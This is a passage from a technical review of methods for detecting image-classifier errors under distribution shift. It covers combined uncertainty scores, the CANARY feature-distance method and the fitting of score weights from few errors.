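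By this standard, the six measures in the combined score are less varied than they look. Entropy, total Fisher information and the Frobenius norm all depend heavily on the same predicted probability, and so does mutual information when dropout acts only on the head. Gaussian-process variance and Fisher entropy are the most likely to add new information. *CORE* (2026) makes a similar objection to two earlier combined scores for detecting unfamiliar images. Both parts of each score come from the same features, so both get worse when those features are poor.

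Kalita and Singh state that if a second signal is independent of whether the prediction is correct, given the network's raw outputs, then no combined score that includes it can rank errors better than the best score computed from those outputs alone. The second signal may still detect errors well by itself, but everything it reveals about errors is already in the outputs.

On clean images, the share of altered images that kept their predicted class added almost no information to the network's confidence scores. With frozen convolutional networks, this measure had an AUROC of 0.819, against 0.876 for maximum probability. Adding it to a regression on two confidence scores changed the result by only 0.001. It did add information under noise, where the network's confidence was misleading.

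A method called CANARY is a more successful use of feature distance. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that ordinary distances mostly measure how well an image fits its class, which maximum probability already captures. They therefore remove the 512 directions in which the training features vary most. In what remains, they measure the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. They convert this distance and the maximum probability into percentiles, s_r and s_m, and combine them as

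S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r,

where a higher S means a more trustworthy prediction.

They tested the score on five networks and 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, including corrupted photographs, drawings and other artistic versions of objects, and photographs that fool standard networks. It matched or beat maximum probability in 382 of 385 cases, measured by excess area under the risk-coverage curve. But the gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for a vision transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4, whose maximum probability was a weaker signal.

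Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method can't detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class. A detector that treats every unfamiliar synthetic picture as a natural photograph may make this kind of error.

### Fitting the weights without shifted examples

CANARY has one weight, chosen using 50,000 clean validation photographs. This weight gave maximum probability between 70% and 95% of the total, so a poor distance signal could do little harm. Seven numbers in the ResNet-50 search were set using 33 errors, and ShiftGuard's fitting set contained 76 errors. With so few errors, a handful of unusual images can change the weights considerably.

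The vision transformer's results suggest that more errors of the same kind wouldn't solve the whole problem. The ResNet-50's errors on Stable Diffusion were split fairly evenly between natural and synthetic pictures, unlike its errors on the new generators. A search run only on the first mixture of errors won't necessarily favour measures that detect the second. In the CIFAR-10H study, even weights chosen on the test images improved little on the best single signal.

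Averaging ranks avoids some problems with standardized sums because extreme values have no special influence. In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) ranked cases by entropy and by robustness, meaning how far the classifier's learned probabilities could change before its prediction did. They then averaged each case's positions in the two rankings. With the weight given to each ranking tuned on training data, the combination was better than both single signals on eight of 14 datasets. On five of the other six, it came within 0.2 percentage points of the better signal. The datasets were tables rather than images and had no deliberate shift.

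In a weighted sum, a low value on one measure can offset a high value on another. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) instead keeps the measures as a vector and uses familiar data to learn how to order such vectors. This allows more flexible combinations, but the ordering is still learned from data that doesn't include the new shift.

Including some shifted images in the fitting data may not be enough either. The extra information Kalita and Singh found under noise didn't carry over to kinds of damage missing from the fitting data. A developer who tunes weights on noisy photographs would therefore need to test those weights separately on blur, new cameras or new image generators.
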